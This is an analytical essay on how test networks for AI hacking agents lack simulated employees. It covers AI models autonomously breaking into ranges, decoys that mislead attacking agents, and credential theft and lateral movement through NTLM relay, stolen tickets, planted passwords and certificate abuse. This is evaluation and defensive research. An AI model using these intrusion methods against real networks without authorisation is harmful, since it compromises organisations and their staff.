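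Even a range without background activity doesn't give repeatable results, because the agents themselves vary so much between runs. In three runs on the web applications, GPT-5.5 found 31 vulnerabilities, but only 17 of them in more than one run. On one internal network, it failed to break into a message server with a standard attack tool in one run, then succeeded in another by writing its own exploit.

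Suppose an agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the timing of users' actions independently adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. Because independent variances add, the total standard deviation is √(20² + 10²), or about 22.4 points. The tester then needs 25% more runs for the same precision, for example ten instead of eight, which is a noticeable but manageable increase. Liu and colleagues already accept an AI defender whose reactions may differ from run to run, and an AI simulating a clerk would be no less predictable.

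Clear scoring is a better reason to leave out simulated users, at least for some ranges. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes, which makes sense because the route is largely fixed. If a simulated administrator logged in to an early machine, an agent might steal that session and jump from step 6 to step 20, and it would be unclear whether it had completed 20 steps or seven. A designer could avoid this by keeping the administrator away from any machine where a login opens a shortcut, but simulated users who never expose anything useful to an attacker serve only part of their purpose.

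The difficulty largely disappears when a test scores only the outcome. On Zero Energy, the agent succeeds if it obtains the Administrator's hash, by any route. AgentCyberRange checks for a marker file on each machine that an agent claims to have taken over. Both methods would work on a network full of simulated users, as long as those users didn't delete the marker files.

Simulated users also add to the cost of a test. Even scripted users take work to prepare. By the earlier estimate, a hundred users run by language models would read about 115 million tokens in a working day, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

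Each parallel run would also need its own simulated employees, with separate machines and accounts, so that the runs don't affect each other. AISI must have run several copies of the network at once when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, because the twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours and the test period, 10 to 13 November, lasted at most 96 hours.

At a median of $168 each, the twelve attack runs come to roughly $2,000 in model usage. The five months of building presumably cost far more, and populating the network would have taken additional time.

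Testers also have a reason not to change an existing range. AISI has run models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and plots their progress on one chart. If it added simulated employees now, newer models' scores would not be comparable with the older ones unless AISI ran the old models again, which it could do only if their developers still offered them.

### What a quiet range can establish

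A range without simulated users can still rank models when their results differ widely. Both versions of Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Adding a few hundred simulated users seems very unlikely to reverse that order. The unchanged ranking of Mahoney and Chan's five intrusion detectors also supports this.

Small differences between models' scores are unreliable whether or not a range has simulated users. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version. If the two versions were equally capable, their nine successes would still split at least this unevenly more than a third of the time. On AgentCyberRange's internal networks, GPT-5.5 leads on every measure. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max comes second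 on a single attempt, with 19.5%, but falls behind Claude Opus 4.7 when Liu and colleagues average three attempts.

Simulated users could change which of two models ranks higher if one is better at analysing protocols and the other is better at reading a company's mail and working out who has access to what. The first would win on Zero Energy as the press accounts describe it, but the second might win in an office with ten years of mail and an administrator who reuses passwords. Agents broke into the Confluence wiki and then failed to search it, which suggests that these are separate skills.

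A quiet range can also show that a capability exists. GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could find its own way through a hardened network. Adding simulated employees would only affect estimates of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. The NCSC makes roughly this distinction. Haigh warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves.

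Failure on a quiet range is much weaker evidence of a model's abilities than success is. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, where it had to find new technical weaknesses in a tidy network. It might have done better in a company of the same size where a technician had logged in to an ordinary workstation or left a password in a spreadsheet. A developer would have to test a model on a network with such openings before citing failures like this one as evidence that the model is safe to release.

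## How does a quiet network change reconnaissance?

An intruder has to find out what a network contains and which parts of it matter. The contents of a quiet range are easy to find because it has few machines, accounts and files. Someone built each of them for the test, so nearly all are part of the challenge. But it can be harder to tell which ones matter, because nobody is using the network.

Suppose a company has three database servers with similar names. The payroll program connects to one all day, another holds a test copy, and the third is no longer used. An intruder who can see these connections goes straight to the payroll server. On a quiet range, all three may look alike, so the intruder has to try each of them. That takes minutes with three servers but could take most of a run with three hundred. The lack of traffic therefore matters most on a large range with many machines but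 no users.

### What an intruder can learn from traffic

Even encrypted traffic shows which computers communicate, when, and how much they send. A machine that 200 workstations contact every morning is probably a domain controller or a file server. One that connects to every server at two in the morning may be making backups, and if so, it holds copies of much of the company's data. A workstation that logs in to dozens of servers probably belongs to an administrator. The traffic also shows when people arrive and leave.

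How much an intruder sees depends on which machine they control. Office networks use switches, which send most packets only to the intended recipient. An intruder on a clerk's workstation sees that computer's own connections and other machines' broadcasts, while an intruder on the file server sees everyone who opens a shared document. Server logs and the directory's record of each account's last login also preserve some of this information. Those records are nearly empty on a quiet range too, so even an agent that never listens to traffic has less to learn from.

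The evidence on how much an intruder gains from watching traffic is indirect. *Perry* (2025) describes a system for testing decoys, the fake machines, accounts or files that defenders add to mislead intruders. One of its scripted attackers imitates the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax and explores the network as it goes. Another starts with knowledge of the network and uses it to pick valuable machines. A combination of fake machines, credentials and data delayed the exploring attacker by 49% but the informed one by only 2.5% on average. Watching traffic would give an intruder only part of the informed attacker's knowledge, so it would probably save less time than this difference suggests.

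Liu and colleagues tested AI agents with different amounts of advance information. In the web applications, telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points. In the internal networks, telling them the layout made little difference for several agents, which still had to work out which machines to attack and how to move between them. A list of machines therefore seems to help less than a hint about where to look. Traffic can provide such a hint, though it shows which machines are important rather than which are vulnerable.

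### What clutter costs a language model

A language model may have to process the same clutter many times. A list of 400 accounts, at 25 tokens each, takes up 10,000 tokens. The agent's software usually sends the record of the run back to the model at each step, so if the list stays in that record for another 50 steps, the model processes 500,000 more tokens. Storing processed text for reuse can reduce the computation, but the list still takes up space in the context, the text a model can take in at once.

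Limited context was already a problem for early attack agents. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 18 prototypes and found that developers had tried to shorten the agent's record or store some of it elsewhere. All but two of the tests used single machines as targets, so they provided little evidence about searching a large network.

Better memory may not be enough. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) found that a set of additions, including a shared memory, significantly improved modular agents, especially in multi-step attacks. But in *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) reviewed stalled runs of an older system and found that the agents still had the evidence they needed but had failed to turn it into a plan. Clutter could make both remembering and planning harder,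 since it fills the context and gives the agent more possible plans to choose from.

A false lead, such as an obsolete password, hinders an agent more the longer the agent pursues it. A quiet range with few false leads hardly tests how soon an agent gives up on them.

Outdated information can also waste steps. If a file server's address changes during a run, the agent may mistake the failed connection for its own error and try to repair a tunnel that isn't broken. On a quiet range, an agent can skip rechecking what it has found without any penalty.

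In a test in *Perry*, the defenders slowed the informed attacker by 54.5% on average by deliberately leaking a false description of the network. An outdated map should slow an attacker less, because most of it is still right.

### Five useful files among 50,000

How much work a search takes depends heavily on how the agent searches. Suppose a shared drive contains five files that would help the attack, such as a note naming the server that holds the protected database. The drive has 50 files in total on one range and 50,000 on another. The average file is 2,000 tokens long, or about three pages.

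The agent can read everything, or it can search for a keyword. A keyword search runs on the range's own machines, so the model uses no tokens on files that don't match. For each match, the search returns one line of 50 tokens. We assume that all five useful files contain the keyword, as do 1% of the others. The agent can then open every match, or it can use the lines to decide which files to open. If it uses the lines, we assume that it keeps all five useful files and rejects 90% of the useless matches. The table gives the average number of tokens for each approach, counting each piece of text only once.

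| Method | Tokens, 50 files | Tokens, 50,000 files | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 100,000 | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Search, then open every match | 11,200 | 1.04 million | 93 |
| Search, then open only promising matches | 10,400 | 135,000 | 13 |

Reading all 50,000 files would use all 100 million tokens that AISI allowed its agent per attempt, while the most careful search would use about 0.14% of them. Good search therefore avoids most of the extra token use caused by clutter, although searching the larger drive still takes 13 times as many tokens as searching the smaller one.

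On the small drive, an agent that reads everything and an agent that searches well both find the five files using a tiny fraction of the token budget, so you can't distinguish them with a test there. On the large drive, only the agent that searches has any tokens left for the rest of the attack.

The calculation overstates how well keyword search works because it assumes that every useful file contains the keyword. If two of the five useful files use different wording, the agent finds only three. On the small drive, it can read the remaining files for less than 100,000 tokens. On the large one, it has to think of better keywords or continue without the missing files.

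The result also depends on what the useless files contain. If a builder fills the drive with generated text that never mentions passwords or databases, a search for those words returns only the five useful files and uses 10,250 tokens, whether the drive holds 50 files or 50,000.

### Professional attackers among decoys

In the Tularosa study, the largest controlled experiment with false targets, professional red-teamers (people whom organisations pay to attack their networks as a test) spent a day attacking a simulated company from the inside. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed the results of 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Each participant had a separate copy of a network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. For 60 participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real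 machines did but resisted every attack. The researchers told about half of all participants that there might be deception on the network.

Participants who faced decoys targeted an average of 22.8 real machines, compared with 32.0 for those who did not. Six participants in the decoy group copied valuable files, compared with 13 in the similarly sized group without decoys. This difference in copying narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055).

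The paper also states that 710 commands named a decoy's address, or 52% of the decoy groups' commands that named any address. That share looks too high. If 60 people each targeted about 23 real machines, they typed nearly 1,400 commands naming real machines, unless many commands named several machines at once. The decoys' share would then be about a third, which is close to the 35% of packets that went to decoys.

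Participants who faced decoys without being warned about them were especially persistent. Their screens showed 3,015 failure messages from one popular attack, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other three groups. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. An AI agent that mistakes a harmless machine for a vulnerable one could waste its budget on similar retries.

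*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes 130 user accounts on the range, 15 of them for administrators, along with files and log entries that staff had created beforehand to make the network look used. Even so, the 2021 paper concludes that the network lacked "realistic messiness", such as mistakes and imperfect users. The researchers suspect that this is why warning people about deception had no statistically significant effect when there were no decoys. In a messier network, participants would have found more harmless oddities to mistake for traps. Some made this mistake anyway, and one blamed non-existent deception for wasting most of a day.

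### Decoys and AI agents

*Perry* also includes a small test with an AI attacker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs against three kinds of decoy defence. Two successes are too few to show much about the success rate. The model's commands are better evidence, since about 90% of them went to decoys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may choose their targets better.

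In the same study, decoys that didn't react to the scripted attackers delayed them, but most attackers still reached their goals because they were fast enough to try every route within the time limit. A language-model agent uses tokens on each attempt, so it is less able to try everything.

Decoys hinder an agent less if it finds the real route early. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested a small model on a web service that leaked a working key, with and without decoys. In both runs with decoys, the model found the key, ignored the decoys and copied the protected records in six requests. In the only run without decoys, it found the key but kept guessing the wrong address for the records until time ran out. Each set-up had only one run, so the comparison can't show how decoys affect success, but it does show that an agent can ignore them without being slowed down.

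Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one, and an even smaller model tried to use it in 19 of 20 runs. The instructions told the model where to look, so the runs did not test whether it could find the key on its own. The result suggests that one obsolete password in an obvious place could mislead an agent more than many obsolete passwords in places it never visits.

*AgentTrap* (2026) tested eight agents on a web application with one vulnerable address and a decoy address that adapted its answers to the attacker. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), the defence reduced attack success from 95.8% to 79.2%. Those percentages would match 23 and 19 successes in 24 attempts, so the difference may come from only a few runs.

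### Why decoys are a poor substitute for clutter

Defenders design decoys to attract attackers, so a decoy may have an obvious weakness or contain a password. Most clutter is dull, like an old lunch menu or a printer with no weaknesses. Unlike a decoy, clutter can also help the attacker, since a forgotten account may still work and a neglected server may lack years of security updates. For both reasons, a decoy probably wastes more of an agent's time than an average piece of clutter.

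But real networks contain far more clutter. Participants in the Tularosa study faced 50 decoys, whereas a company's shared drives can hold hundreds of thousands of files. Decoy experiments could therefore overstate how much each distraction hinders an attacker and still understate how hard it is to search a real network.

Agents may also learn to avoid decoys by recognising them as fake. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work in which suitable prompts made agents good at spotting decoys. That skill would be little help with a real server that is useless to the attacker. Unlike ordinary clutter, some decoys also respond to the attacker, as *AgentTrap*'s does.

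The closest substitute is a real machine with no exploitable weakness, like most of the extra machines in AgentCyberRange. Liu and colleagues had no version of the networks without the extra machines, so the effect of these machines on success rates is unknown. If nobody uses them, the agents also had to search a large network without the traffic that could have guided them, which may be harder than searching a busy office network of the same size.

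## How do absent users change credential theft and lateral movement?

An intruder who has found the payroll server usually still needs an account with rights on it to get in. In an office, many of the chances to steal one arise because people are at work. On a quiet range, those chances don't exist unless the builder creates a substitute.

### Credentials that depend on people

Some credentials cross the network. When an employee opens a shared folder, their computer has to prove the employee's identity to the file server. In NTLM, an older Windows login method that many networks still allow, the server sends a random number, called a challenge, and the computer returns a value calculated from that number and the hash of the employee's password. If the employee mistypes the server's name, or an old shortcut leads to a server that no longer exists, the computer may send a request for the address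 to other machines on the local network. An intruder on that network can then pose as the missing server and receive the calculated value.

The intruder can try to recover the password from that value by testing millions of likely passwords on another computer until one gives the same result. The intruder can also forward the exchange to a real server as it happens and log in as the employee. Both attacks require someone to attempt a login while the intruder is listening. Even on a quiet range, computers log in with their own accounts, but Windows gives those accounts long random passwords that the intruder won't guess.

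Other credentials stay on the machine where someone logs in. *Heat-ray*, a Microsoft study (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), explains how this happens under Kerberos, the main login system of Active Directory. After the user enters a password, the domain controller issues a ticket-granting ticket, which the computer keeps so the user doesn't have to enter the password again. To open a file on another machine, the computer uses this ticket to get a service ticket, which works only for that machine.

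Because of this difference, the way an administrator does a job can affect which credentials are exposed. A technician who logs in to a clerk's workstation to change a setting leaves a ticket-granting ticket there, and anyone who controls the workstation can use it to act as the technician elsewhere. If the technician makes the change remotely from their own computer, the workstation receives only a service ticket, which is useless on other machines. A range builder who scripts all administration as remote requests will get plausible traffic and event logs, but no administrator's credentials for an intruder to steal.

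| Source of the credential | What someone has to do | On a quiet range |
|---|---|---|
| Login attempt on the network | Open a folder or program while the intruder listens | Missing |
| Traces of a session | Log in to a machine that the intruder controls | Missing, unless the builder leaves an account logged in |
| Recorded keystrokes | Type a password during the attack | Missing |
| Answer to a fraudulent message | Read it and act on it | Missing |
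| Password in mail, a note or a script | Write it down at some time before the attack | Present if the builder planted it |
| Guessable password | Choose a weak one at some time before the attack | Present if the builder set one |

The last two rows depend only on past user activity, so a builder can reproduce them without running simulated users. The other four require user activity during the test. Builders plant passwords as a substitute for these four, and those passwords are available throughout the test.

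### Lateral movement as a graph

Security researchers often draw a network as a graph whose points are machines and accounts. A link means that whoever controls one point can control the next. Dunagan and colleagues also include security groups, which give many accounts the same rights. In their graph, a login links a machine to an account, membership links an account to a group, and administrator rights link an account or a group to a machine. Rights and memberships seldom change from day to day, but the link created by a login lasts only as long as the session.

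Suppose a network has five machines: a clerk's workstation, a meeting-room computer, a file server, a database server and a domain controller. The clerk has administrator rights on the meeting-room computer because she sets up presentations there. A server administrator has rights on the file server and the database server. Only a separate account has rights on the domain controller, and it never logs in anywhere else.

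An intruder takes over the clerk's workstation while she is logged in. Her session gives the intruder access to her account, which has rights on the meeting-room computer, so the intruder can take over that machine as well. The intruder can go no further, because nobody else is logged in to either machine.

At 14:00 the server administrator logs in to the meeting-room computer to repair the projector software. This links that computer to the administrator's account and extends the route to the file server and the database server, though the domain controller stays out of reach throughout. The link disappears when the administrator logs out at 14:20, but an intruder who copied the ticket at 14:10 can keep using it until it expires. One who searched the computer at 13:50 and moved on has missed the only way to the database.

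If the people are removed but every permission is kept, the intruder still holds the clerk's workstation, but no link leads out of it. To make the database reachable, the builder has to add another link, such as a file on the workstation containing the server administrator's password. That route is always open and bypasses the meeting-room computer. It tests whether an agent searches a disk thoroughly, but not whether the agent can recognise a machine that administrators visit, take it over and wait.

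### Identity snowballs in a real organisation

Dunagan and colleagues drew such a graph for a single organisation, using 8.5 days of records from March 2007. It covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They call the attack they studied an "identity snowball" because each machine the intruder takes over may supply identities that give access to more machines.

The graph had about 4.5 million links. Most were group memberships, and nearly 690,000 were administrator rights. Only 130,796 (2.9%) were logins, but these are the only links in the graph that lead out of a machine. A copy of the network with no logins could therefore keep 97% of the links and still leave an intruder on one machine with no path to any other. The intruder would need something the graph leaves out, such as a software flaw or a password in a file.

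The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where at least one user had logged in. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. The sample excluded machines with no logins, which must have made up at least a third of the total, since the records contain only 130,796 different pairs of machine and account.

The figure of 981 is based on the assumption that people keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder who has missed a user can wait for the next login. Dunagan and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that logins never recur and every ticket vanishes immediately after login. Starting from 100 random machines, the median intruder could still reach over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

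These are paths in a graph, and nobody carried out the attacks. The calculation assumes that an intruder with administrator rights on a machine can always take control of it, but firewalls sometimes prevent this. The records are almost twenty years old, and Windows has since added protections such as Credential Guard. The same analysis today would probably find fewer reachable machines in a well-run company, but any network that lets administrators log in to ordinary workstations still has such links.

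In the same study, removing the administrator rights of 167 groups, without changing any logins, cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to about 503. Limiting powerful accounts to one machine each instead cut it only to about 776. The snowball depends on both careless logins and excessive rights. If the simulated users added to a range have rights only on their own computers, an intruder who steals their credentials can't use them to reach other machines.

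Some of the most dangerous logins came from maintenance scripts, which used a highly privileged account to log in to large numbers of machines. An intruder on any one of those machines could have taken over the rest. A range builder can reproduce these logins with a scheduled task, without simulating an employee.

### The chance that an administrator logs in

A test lasts hours, but an administrator may log in to a particular workstation only a few times a year. *Breaking The Attack Graph* (Simakov, 2018) allows for this by weighting each link by the probability that a certain user will connect from one machine to another. For a test of an AI agent, the relevant probability is that of a login during the run.

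Suppose logins arrive at random, at an average rate of r per hour, and the intruder holds the machine for T hours. Divide that time into n short slices. The chance of a login in one slice is about rT/n, so the chance that all the slices pass without one is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT). The chance of at least one login is therefore

1 − e^(−rT)

If an administrator logs in once every 120 hours (three working weeks), r is 1/120 per hour. In an eight-hour run, rT is then 0.067 and the chance is about 6%. If a script logs the administrator in every five minutes, rT is 96 and the chance is almost 100%. With no users, r and the chance are both zero.

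| Time on the machine | No users | One login per 120 hours | One login per 8 hours | Scripted login every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 0.1% | 2% | Practically 100% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 2% | 22% | Practically 100% |
| 8 hours | 0 | 6% | 63% | Practically 100% |
| 42.6 hours | 0 | 30% | 99.5% | Practically 100% |

GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy is the longest in the table. A run of that length is almost five times as likely as an eight-hour run to include an administrator login, if the administrator logs in once every 120 hours. A slow agent may therefore have more chances to catch a login than a fast one that gives up early.

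Overactive simulated users can make a range easier to attack than a real network. If the administrator really logs in once per 120 hours, an eight-hour test with a login every five minutes is about fifteen times as likely to include at least one login as eight hours in the office. An agent that needs the administrator's session to succeed could then score close to 100% in the test but have about a 6% chance in the office. In the quiet range, the same agent would score zero, which understates its chance.

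If the administrator logs in at a realistic rate, the chance that they never appear in twelve eight-hour runs is e^(−0.8), or 45%. The tester could then use all twelve runs and learn nothing about how the agent handles an administrator's session. It may be better to schedule one login in every run and report the result as the success rate when an administrator logs in. This differs from the success rate in an office, where the administrator may not log in during an attack.

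The formula ignores the fact that real logins cluster. If the technician usually comes three times in one afternoon because the first repair failed, the average may still be one login per 120 hours, but these afternoons come about 360 hours apart, and the chance of catching a login in eight hours falls to about 2%. The formula also assumes that the agent notices every session. An agent that searches the machine's memory once an hour will find a twenty-minute session only one time in three, which also lowers the chance to about 2%.

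An intruder who controls more machines is more likely to catch an administrator login, because the machines' login rates add up. With ten workstations that each receive one administrator login per 120 hours on average, the chance of at least one login in eight hours rises to 49%. This is partly why a snowball attack speeds up as it grows. On a range with three workstations, an agent can't improve its chances much this way, even if the builder has copied each machine's login rate exactly.

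### Game of Active Directory

A test from early 2025 shows how much the timing of simulated users' activity can matter. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) used Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free practice network from the security company Orange Cyberdefense with many deliberate weaknesses. Their version had three domain controllers and two other servers. It had no employee workstations, but it emulated several active users through periodic network activity. They chose GOAD partly because they considered background activity that an attacker can abuse to be an essential part of a real company network.

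Happe and Cito's agent combined two older OpenAI models. o1 kept the plan and chose the next task, and GPT-4o wrote the commands. In six two-hour runs, the agent took over between one and three accounts per run, and five different accounts in all. They counted an account as taken over only if the agent obtained its password or successfully used a stolen ticket or hash. Almost 36% of the agent's commands were invalid, but it corrected enough of them to make progress.

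GOAD's simulated users act at least once every five minutes. Happe and Cito set their software to stop every command after ten minutes, so that an agent listening to the network would always catch something before the time ran out. They acknowledge that on a real network, the software would instead need to keep listening and alert the agent when something arrives.

Whether a misdirected login attempt every five minutes is realistic depends on whose logins the agent is trying to capture. That rate may be a fair imitation of a whole department, but not of one valuable account. If an office has 200 employees and each makes one such attempt per 40-hour week, there is an average of five an hour, and an agent that listens for ten minutes has a 57% chance of catching at least one. If the agent needs the login of a particular administrator who makes such an attempt once in 120 hours, the chance is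 about one in 700.

The agent did use the simulated activity to capture authentication data from the users' login attempts, and Happe and Cito list this data among the starting points for its password cracking. They don't report how many of the five accounts came from this data. The agent also tried common passwords on many accounts, searched shared folders, and asked domain controllers for data encrypted with a user's password, which it could then try to crack. None of these other methods requires a user to be active. Happe and Cito didn't run the agent with the simulated users switched off, so we can't tell from their results how much easier the users made the attack.

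The agent never used a stolen hash or ticket to log in elsewhere without first cracking it in any of the runs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about snowball attacks, which depend on using other people's sessions, and better evidence about stealing a first account.

Frequent activity can also hide an agent's mistakes. In one type of failure, the planning model sent the other model an instruction to crack a password hash but left out the hash. The second model then looked for a saved copy or tried to capture the hash again. In Happe and Cito's example, the hash came from a domain controller, which would supply it again on request. A hash captured from a user's login attempt is harder to replace. On GOAD the user tries again within five minutes, but in an office the agent might wait days for another attempt, so the same omission could end the attack.

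Three files planted in GOAD's shared folders contained passwords or hints that varied greatly in difficulty. The first was a script with a readable password for one account, which the agent recognised whenever it examined the script. The second contained an encrypted password that the agent failed to decrypt. The third was a message mentioning "Needle" from Jon to Arya, two users named after characters in the series *Game of Thrones*. The agent noticed the names but didn't match them to accounts on the network or try "Needle" as a password. To do that, it would have had to consider what the message meant to Jon and Arya, as an intruder would have to do with a real employee's notes.

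The agent was better at guessing how people choose passwords. It recognised the *Game of Thrones* theme and suggested passwords to suit each character. It also tried a season followed by 2022, the year its instructions gave for the network's setup. Such guesses work only if the passwords resemble those people choose. If a builder's script gives every simulated employee a password of twenty random characters, guessing fails however skilled the agent is. If the builder picks weak passwords so that the attack can succeed, the success rate depends on that choice.

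Researchers still use GOAD. *PentestJudge* (2025) recorded agents attacking a private copy of the network, and *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) used GOAD as a benchmark for software that combines several models. Newer results are harder to interpret because walkthroughs of GOAD are public, so a recent model may have learned its passwords, or that listening for a few minutes will help. Happe and Cito looked for signs of this, such as an agent using a GOAD password it hadn't yet found, and saw none. Tests of newer models on GOAD would need the same check.

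### Which steps needed users in CISA's exercises?

Red teams with permission to attack real organisations have real employees around them. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA described two simultaneous exercises it had carried out, one at a government services organisation (A) and one at a water and wastewater utility (B). *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team gained full control of the domain at both. *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (IntelFusions, 2026) adds details about organisation A. The table sorts the main steps by what made them possible.

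| Organisation | What the red team did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Used a web application's default passwords to send mail from an internal address | A neglected setting |
| A | Gained four workstations through fraudulent mail | Employees at work |
| A | Obtained certificates in the names of privileged accounts and took over the domain | A faulty certificate template |
| A | Found passwords on an administrator's workstation, saved database connections and cloud keys with no expiry date | Files from earlier work |
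| B | Got employees to run malicious files, until staff isolated the machines | Employees at work |
| B | Found a service account's password in a file on a software distribution server and used the account to take over the domain | A file from earlier work and excessive rights |
| B | Followed saved remote-desktop files and a stored password towards the plant's control network | Files from earlier work |
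| B | Reactivated a disabled account that owned an application with access to all employees' mail | An account left over from earlier work |

In both exercises, the red team first needed employees to answer phishing emails. Organisation B's staff reacted so quickly that the team had to continue from an assumed breach, as on AISI's ranges. By Paganini's account, none of the team's later steps to take over either domain required an administrator to be logged in. At organisation A, a certificate template let an ordinary user request a certificate for someone else, including an administrator, and at organisation B the decisive password was in a file.

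The red team again made use of people at work when it recorded keystrokes and screens on the security staff's own workstations at organisation A. It did this to learn whether anyone had noticed the attack, but the same method could have captured passwords. On a range with no active users, it would record nothing.

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an earlier exercise in which the red team got in without any employee's help. The team used a web shell, a small program that runs an attacker's commands on a web server, which another company had left there after a previous security test. From that server, the team compromised the organisation's whole domain.

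These cases suggest that a builder with limited time should start with old files, neglected accounts and bad settings. A range could reproduce the takeover of both domains without simulated users if it contained the right files, accounts and settings in realistic numbers and places. CISA's team found useful passwords on an administrator's workstation, a distribution server and an intermediate server on the way to the control network. Planting a single password on the agent's first machine would make the search much shorter.

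The cases fit less well with Heat-ray's picture of a network that an attacker can take over through its logins. Sessions may matter less than they did in 2007, because Windows protects them better and administrators take more care about where they log in. Or red teams may take the easiest route they find because their time is limited. If organisation A had fixed its certificate template, the team might have had to wait for an administrator to log in to one of its four workstations.

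## What does background activity change when someone is watching?

A stolen password also helps an intruder avoid notice, because the login looks like the employee's. This matters only if a person or a program is checking logins, so simulated users don't make an intruder harder to detect on a range without monitoring. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team, so nobody had to tell the agents' logins from those of employees.

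Detection becomes too easy on a range with monitoring but no users, as Nikolov and Braje warned. A defender there can treat every login to the finance server as hostile and nearly always be right, but the same rule in an office would lock out the finance department.

### How many alerts are real?

Suppose a company's network produces a million harmless events a day, such as logins, name lookups and opened files, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes 1,000 false alerts. If an attacker causes 20 events on the same day and the detector flags half of them, that adds 10 true alerts. Only 10 of the 1,010 alerts, or about 1%, come from the attack.

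In general, if the attack consists of A events and the detector notices a share d of them, and if there are B harmless events with a false-alarm rate of f, then

share of alerts that are real = dA / (dA + fB)

On a network with no harmless events, B is zero, so the share is 100% whatever the false-alarm rate. A detector that would wrongly flag half of all office logins looks as precise on that network as one that would wrongly flag one in a thousand.

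| Situation | False alerts | True alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| The detector notices every attack event | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| The attack causes 2,000 events | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| No harmless events | 0 | 10 | 100% |

At five minutes per alert, one analyst would need 84 hours to check all 1,010. In an eight-hour day she can check 96. If she picks them at random, she has a 63% chance of opening at least one real alert, and she would then have to recognise it among about 95 false ones. On the quiet network she could check all ten in under an hour. An AI defender could read every alert, but it would still have to decide which ones to act on.

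Adding a few simulated users doesn't solve the problem, because measuring false-alarm rates this low takes a lot of harmless activity. Hürten and colleagues trained a detector on traffic from five simulated users, and it recognised practically all of the roughly 5,300 harmless connections in its test data. Even if a detector makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 5,300 connections that is 0.057%, which would mean more than 500 false alerts in a day with a million events.

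The attack also made up a large part of their traffic. Even in the dataset with more realistic delays, 1.5% of connections were malicious, about 750 times the share in the example above. The detector's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.88 on the denser dataset to 0.82 on this one, but the failed lookups described earlier cut it to 0.27. For this detector, a new kind of harmless traffic lowered the score far more than a smaller share of attacks did, so a builder who only adds more familiar traffic may miss the harder test. The DARPA evaluations had a similar weakness, since their precise false-alarm rates came from flawed background traffic.

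### An AI attacker against AI defenders

In experiments published in April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defenders, but no simulated employees, to a range. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked four networks with and without the defenders, which were language models. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model meant to run on an organisation's own hardware.

Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source collection of practice networks. Each attack lasted an hour, and the attacker had to collect a marker file, or flag, from each machine. The other two were commercial exercises from the company CYBER RANGES. Scenario A is a technology company's network with an Active Directory domain. Scenario B joins a healthcare provider and a government agency, each with its own directory. In these exercises, the researchers counted the machines the attacker gained full control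 of. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrators' passwords and a complete description of the network.

| Network | Without defenders | With defenders |
|---|---|---|
| EquifaxSmall (MHBench, 6 machines) | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 with one defended machine; none with all defended |
| EnterpriseA (MHBench, 30 machines) | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with one defended machine; none with all defended |
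| Scenario A | 6 of 13 machines in one session, 11 in another | Opus 4.6: 6 of 13; alias2-mini: 11 of 13 |
| Scenario B | All 15 machines, after about 48 hours over several sessions | None with either defender, in sessions of about 7 and 5 hours |

The paper's summary gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0–55%. The upper figure seems to come from Scenario A, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. The range leaves out the alias2-mini run on the same scenario, where the defender saved no machines, and the runs with a single defended machine, where the attacker still collected 60% to 70% of the flags.

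The comparison on Scenario A is also weak because workstation crashes limited the attacker to 6 machines in the first undefended session. The drop from 11 to 6 is therefore no larger than the difference between two undefended sessions. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues date the theft of the domain's password hashes, which gave the attacker control of the domain, to hour 4.5 of the defended session, yet they report that the defender tripled the time to compromise, from about 4 hours to 12.

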